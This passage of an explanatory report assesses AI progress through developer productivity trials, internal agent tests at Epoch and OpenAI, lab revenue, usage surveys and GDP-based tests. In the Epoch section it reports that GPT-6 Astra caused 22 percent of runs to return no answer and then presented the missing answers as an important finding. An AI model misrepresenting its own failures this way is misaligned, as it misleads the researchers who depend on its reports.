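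METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

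The tasks that developers did submit hint at the size of this effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the pseudonymous TFD (2026), estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That difference is in the direction METR's explanation requires. Even the larger speedup was small, although AI may have sped up the tasks that developers refused to submit much more.

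### Why Anthropic's staff report 4x

The 4x average that Lifland and colleagues took from Anthropic's staff survey dates from April 2026. It is a geometric mean, so one person at 2x and another at 8x would average 4x.

| Who | When | How they measured it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 open-source developers | February to June 2025 | Timed tasks, with AI allowed at random | 0.84x |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | Same method | 1.2x |
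| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | Same method | 1.04x |
| Anthropic staff | April 2026 | Their own estimates | 4x |

Newer models could explain much of the difference. Seven months earlier, the figure from Anthropic's surveys was only 1.25x, close to what METR measured among its returning developers at about that time. Either the tools improved greatly over the winter, or the staff overestimated them by more than before.

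Self-reports can be wrong by a wide margin. In METR's first trial, developers thought a task took 0.80 times as long with AI when it took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their true uplift would be about 2.7x, so an error of this size would not be enough to bring 4x down to 1.2x. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor at a different company a year later.

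The people studied also differ. Anthropic's staff work at the company that makes the tool and use it heavily, while METR's second experiment lost many of the developers who relied on AI most. The choice of tasks matters too, because people with agents take on different work. Someone who uses AI to build a chart tool in one hour instead of eight may report an uplift of 8x, but if they would never have built it by hand, the tool may not be worth eight hours of their time.

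Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. If it takes half the working day and AI makes it four times as fast, the same day's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the time, an overall speedup of 1.6x. Lifland and colleagues cite a similar private estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of 1.7x for all AI research labour.

Anthropic's output suggests a somewhat higher figure. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argued that this implies an uplift of more than 2x for researchers if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and agents that write longer code would inflate the figure. On this evidence, an uplift of around 2x at Anthropic in mid-2026 is easier to defend than 1.2x or 4x, but nobody has measured it in a randomised trial.

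### Tests inside Epoch and OpenAI

Epoch AI's staff have tested AI on their own jobs, which avoids some of the artificiality of benchmarks. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave agents three tasks: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing a newsletter article from supplied data, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. The agents failed all three. Ho gave about forty comments on the newsletter article and still preferred to rewrite it from scratch. Moving an article takes him about two tedious hours, and the agent that got furthest made up the footnotes.

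In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye repeated the exercise more systematically in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), using a checklist of what they would expect from an employee. They gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average.

Hong and colleagues still count 65 percent as a failure, because a person has to find and fix the rest, which may be the hardest part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A draft with such a mistake can look finished, and a reader who trusts it could be worse off than with no draft.

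The average can also hide progress. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they keep dropping tasks that AI has mastered, the average could stay well below 100 percent while AI takes over more of the work.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores of any model. The results show that a model can lead the ECI and still not produce work that Epoch would accept without revision. They cover only a handful of tasks at one small organisation, so they can't show how much of the economy AI could automate.

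OpenAI has much more data, because it can follow the tasks that its researchers give to agents every day. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a trained model for its users.

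An agent that succeeds on 46 percent of tasks can save a lot of time or none, depending on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the researcher redoes every failure from scratch, the average time falls to about 1 hour 57 minutes, an uplift of 1.5x. At March's success rate of 23 percent, the uplift would have been only 1.1x. If briefing and checking took an hour and a half, using the agent would slightly slow the researcher down, even at 46 percent.

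The doubling since March is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The rate could rise because they have learned what agents are good at, or fall because they have grown more ambitious. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) explains that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. If the November figures come from the same method, they should be treated with caution, because the RLI judge scored newer models generously, though it is often easier to verify that code works than that a client would accept a design. The September report also says that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

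Agents that complete many such tasks may still struggle to do research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a new training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on their experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain.

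## Revenue, usage and economic growth

While a trial like Owen and Bye's covers a few tasks that its designers chose, revenue reflects the decisions of many customers who have tried AI on their own work and found it worth the price. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which seem to make up most of the market for frontier AI. Their joint revenue run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, equivalent to 7.5-fold growth over a full year, compared with 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

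Better figures for Anthropic came out when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November. Its revenue from July to September was $16.956 billion, up from $11.555 billion in the previous quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). OpenAI is still private. The Wall Street Journal reported that its run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's expectations (cited in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

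| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | $9 billion | about $21 billion | $30 billion |
| July to August | $65 billion | over $40 billion | $105 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion | about $50 billion | about $131 billion |

Growth has clearly slowed since the summer. Anthropic's run rate rose by a quarter in the three months to the end of October, a pace of about 2.4-fold a year. It is unclear whether the slowdown will last. Ehsan calculates that the run rate reached about $71 billion at the end of September and rose by another $10 billion in October alone, a pace of nearly fivefold a year. Epoch AI had earlier found weak evidence that Anthropic's annual growth had slowed from tenfold to sevenfold after July 2025, but the run rate then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

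### Better models or more customers

You and Bye ask how much of the growth comes from better models and how much from diffusion. Growth from better models can continue as long as the models keep improving. Diffusion slows after a few years, because most people who want the product already have it. ChatGPT's early history shows how the two can combine. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022 and reached an annualized $1 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT made its models useful to ordinary people. Growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, growth could soon slow again, unless further improvements make models useful for other kinds of work and each improvement starts a new wave of adoption.

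Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, which means that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year before. Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold, so if the retention figure covers all customers, roughly three-quarters of current revenue comes from customers who were already paying a year ago. The data don't show whether these customers are spending more because the models can do more or because more of their staff have started to use them.

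You and Bye extend this growth to the size of the world economy. Six triplings would multiply $105 billion by 729, to about $77 trillion, and a seventh would take it well past the $100 trillion or so that the world produces in a year. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but argue that within about six years either the growth must slow or AI will have reshaped the economy. Slower growth would not change this timeline much. If the combined run rate only doubled each year from October's $131 billion, it would still pass $100 trillion in less than ten years. The comparison is only one of scale, because GDP, unlike revenue, leaves out what firms spend on each other's products as inputs.

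### What revenue misses

OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud platforms differently. You and Bye explain that OpenAI books only the share that the platform passes on, while Anthropic books the full price. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, also found that Anthropic's filing uses this gross accounting. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. If the platforms kept 20 percent, Anthropic's $81 billion would be about $73 billion under OpenAI's method. Its growth rate would hardly change if the proportion of sales made through the platforms stayed the same.

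A run rate can also vary widely depending on the formula used to calculate it. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. It already used this formula in May, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026), so its recent figures are at least comparable with each other. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own. Huxiu's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026), a Chinese business article, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's run rate in September was just under $50 billion, not the $70 billion circulating among investors. Most of the difference came from how revenue was recognised.

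Revenue can understate progress when prices fall. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. If the price of some kind of work falls tenfold and customers buy five times as much of it, the developer's revenue halves. So far, demand has grown fast enough to outweigh falling prices. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have risen by 52 percent instead of 47.

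Much of AI's use brings in no subscription revenue. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without paying, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the value of such use by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to go without generative AI for a month. They put the benefit to US users at $97 billion in 2024, many times what the AI companies earned from those users.

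Some revenue is a poor sign of usefulness. Fried reports that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Outside experts think much of this came from distillation, in which a developer queries a model an enormous number of times to train another one. Huxiu reports that Anthropic has restricted such use. The restrictions lower its revenue without making Claude less capable.

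A more basic problem is that customers choose among the models on sale, so a company's revenue depends on how its model compares with its rivals'. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter largely to a period when its models were less attractive than competitors', though they were still improving. OpenAI is an even clearer case, because its revenue stalled in the autumn even though GPT-6.2 Astra shares the top of the ECI with Claude Fable 5.2. The Journal's report partly blames the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Either the index doesn't measure something that customers care about, or having one of the best models is not enough to increase revenue when a rival's is as good. Adding the two companies' revenue together removes the effect of competition between them, but not the effect of cheaper Chinese models or of large customers building their own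 tools.

Finally, a model that a company uses only internally earns no revenue. Rijo notes that Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Such a speed-up would affect revenue only through later products. This is a problem for the AI Futures Project's revenue anchor, because it uses revenue to date the work that sales reflect least directly.

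### How investors read the figures

Optimistic investors see the small amount that firms spend on AI as a reason to expect growth. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that in the third quarter this came to less than 0.1 percent of their expenses. "We are so early," the technology analyst Ben Bajarin wrote, pointing to the nearly $1.5 trillion a year that businesses outside China spend on enterprise software. These investors expect the gap between what the models can do and what customers pay to close as more firms adopt the models.

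The case against starts with Anthropic's own commitments, mostly for computing, which had reached about $895 billion by early November, while many of its customers pay by usage and could leave at any time. Its five largest customers supply a quarter of its revenue. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz set out both cases and thought each was simple. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated that monthly sales had barely grown between July and September. Some attendees at an October investor meeting expected the slowdown to hold down Anthropic's valuation, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*.

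Investors have so far sided with the optimists. Anthropic listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), more than 18 times its October run rate, and its shares had risen 45 percent by 4 December. That price is a forecast of profits rather than a measure of what Claude can do now. It is also weak evidence about AI in general, because profits depend on competition. If several companies sold equally capable models at close to cost, their customers would get most of the benefit and their shareholders very little.

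### AGI defined by profit

Microsoft and OpenAI used profit to define AGI. Microsoft was to lose access to OpenAI's new technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so the companies needed a definition they could apply. In December 2024, The Information reported that their 2023 agreement set the threshold at AI systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit.

Profit is easier to verify than general intelligence, but critics thought the definition had little to do with AGI. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars and did not expect to make a profit until 2029, so Microsoft might keep its access for a decade or more, however capable the models became. The definition could also be met too early, since a popular chatbot might earn $100 billion from advertising without being able to do most cognitive work. OpenAI's models improved during 2026, but its operating loss grew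 from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $13.5 billion in the third, which took it further from meeting the definition.

The companies replaced this arrangement in October 2025. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 either way. The companies did not publish any criteria for the panel. In April 2026 they also agreed that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

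### Who uses AI, and for what

Usage records cover free use as well as paid. For its Economic Index, Anthropic matches samples of Claude conversations to a US government list of job tasks, and notes whether users hand over the whole task or work through it with the model. The results are shares of Claude's use, so they can show that programming accounts for more of it than legal work, but not how much of a programmer's job Claude does.

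OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, reports that in July 2025 about 700 million people sent 18 billion messages each week. About 73 percent of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. The study covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out the business customers who, according to The Next Web, now provide most of OpenAI's revenue.

Outside surveys cover people regardless of which AI product they use. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent said they used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported in December that a quarter of US businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures. The two results are compatible because most businesses are small, and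 a survey of businesses can count a shop with three employees the same as a bank with thousands.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent, even as the AI companies' revenue grew several-fold. Customers may be spending more without earning more. But the share would also stay flat if companies that had already reported an effect were seeing larger gains, and the retention figures suggest that much of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers.

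### Nadella's growth test

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed judging AI progress by economic growth rather than by any of these figures. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview, Patel asked him what would happen if Microsoft's $13 billion of yearly AI revenue grew tenfold. Nadella answered that GDP growth had to come first. He said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," and called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for AI companies to announce that they had reached AGI.

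People usually quote only Nadella's 10 percent threshold, but just before that in the transcript he named 10 percent, then 7, and then 5 percent for the developed world after inflation. These thresholds describe very different economies. He also said that the developed world's growth of about 2 percent would be zero after inflation, although the usual 2 percent figure is already adjusted for inflation.

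| Annual growth | Years for output to double | Output after ten years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 |
| 7% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 7 | 2.6 |

An economy growing 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing 10 percent a year would grow 28-fold in the same period. Patel calculated that 10 percent growth would add about $10 trillion to the world economy each year, and asked why Microsoft was spending only $80 billion on computing capacity rather than $800 billion. Nadella replied that supply and demand have to match at some point. Patel pointed out that railway builders had not waited for ticket sales before building, and Nadella answered that many of them had lost money.

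AI has not brought the US economy anywhere near these thresholds. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effects of the stock market boom. These are total gains to date, not annual additions to growth. The first figure is small partly because most of the money is spent on imports, which don't count towards US output. It also doesn't measure what AI can do, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

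Measurement error explains little of the gap. Epoch AI has found that official statistics understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Correcting for that would raise a 2 percent growth rate to 2.3 percent, and output would double in about 30 years instead of 35.

Economists have other reasons to expect productivity statistics to lag behind a new technology. In 1987, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," and US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson offer an explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). If a firm takes 10 of its 100 employees off their usual work for a year to reorganise the firm around AI, the statistics count their hours but largely miss the value of the new methods they create. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, then rises when the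 firm begins to benefit. Nadella expects a delay for a similar reason, saying later in the interview that changing how companies work would be a real challenge even once capable agents existed.

Whether his test could give warning in time therefore depends on how AI develops. If Erdil is right that full automation is well over a decade away and will come through many kinds of work, growth should rise over several years and show up in the statistics while much of the change was still ahead. If AI first speeds up AI research, as Patel and Kokotajlo expect, the most important change could happen inside a few companies while GDP looked normal. Even a real acceleration would take time to confirm, because statisticians revise their early estimates and one strong year can have other causes. In 2021, for example, the US economy grew by about 6 percent while recovering from the pandemic. Nadella said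 he judged how much computing capacity to build by what customers were paying Microsoft to run AI models, so his own decisions did not have to wait for GDP.
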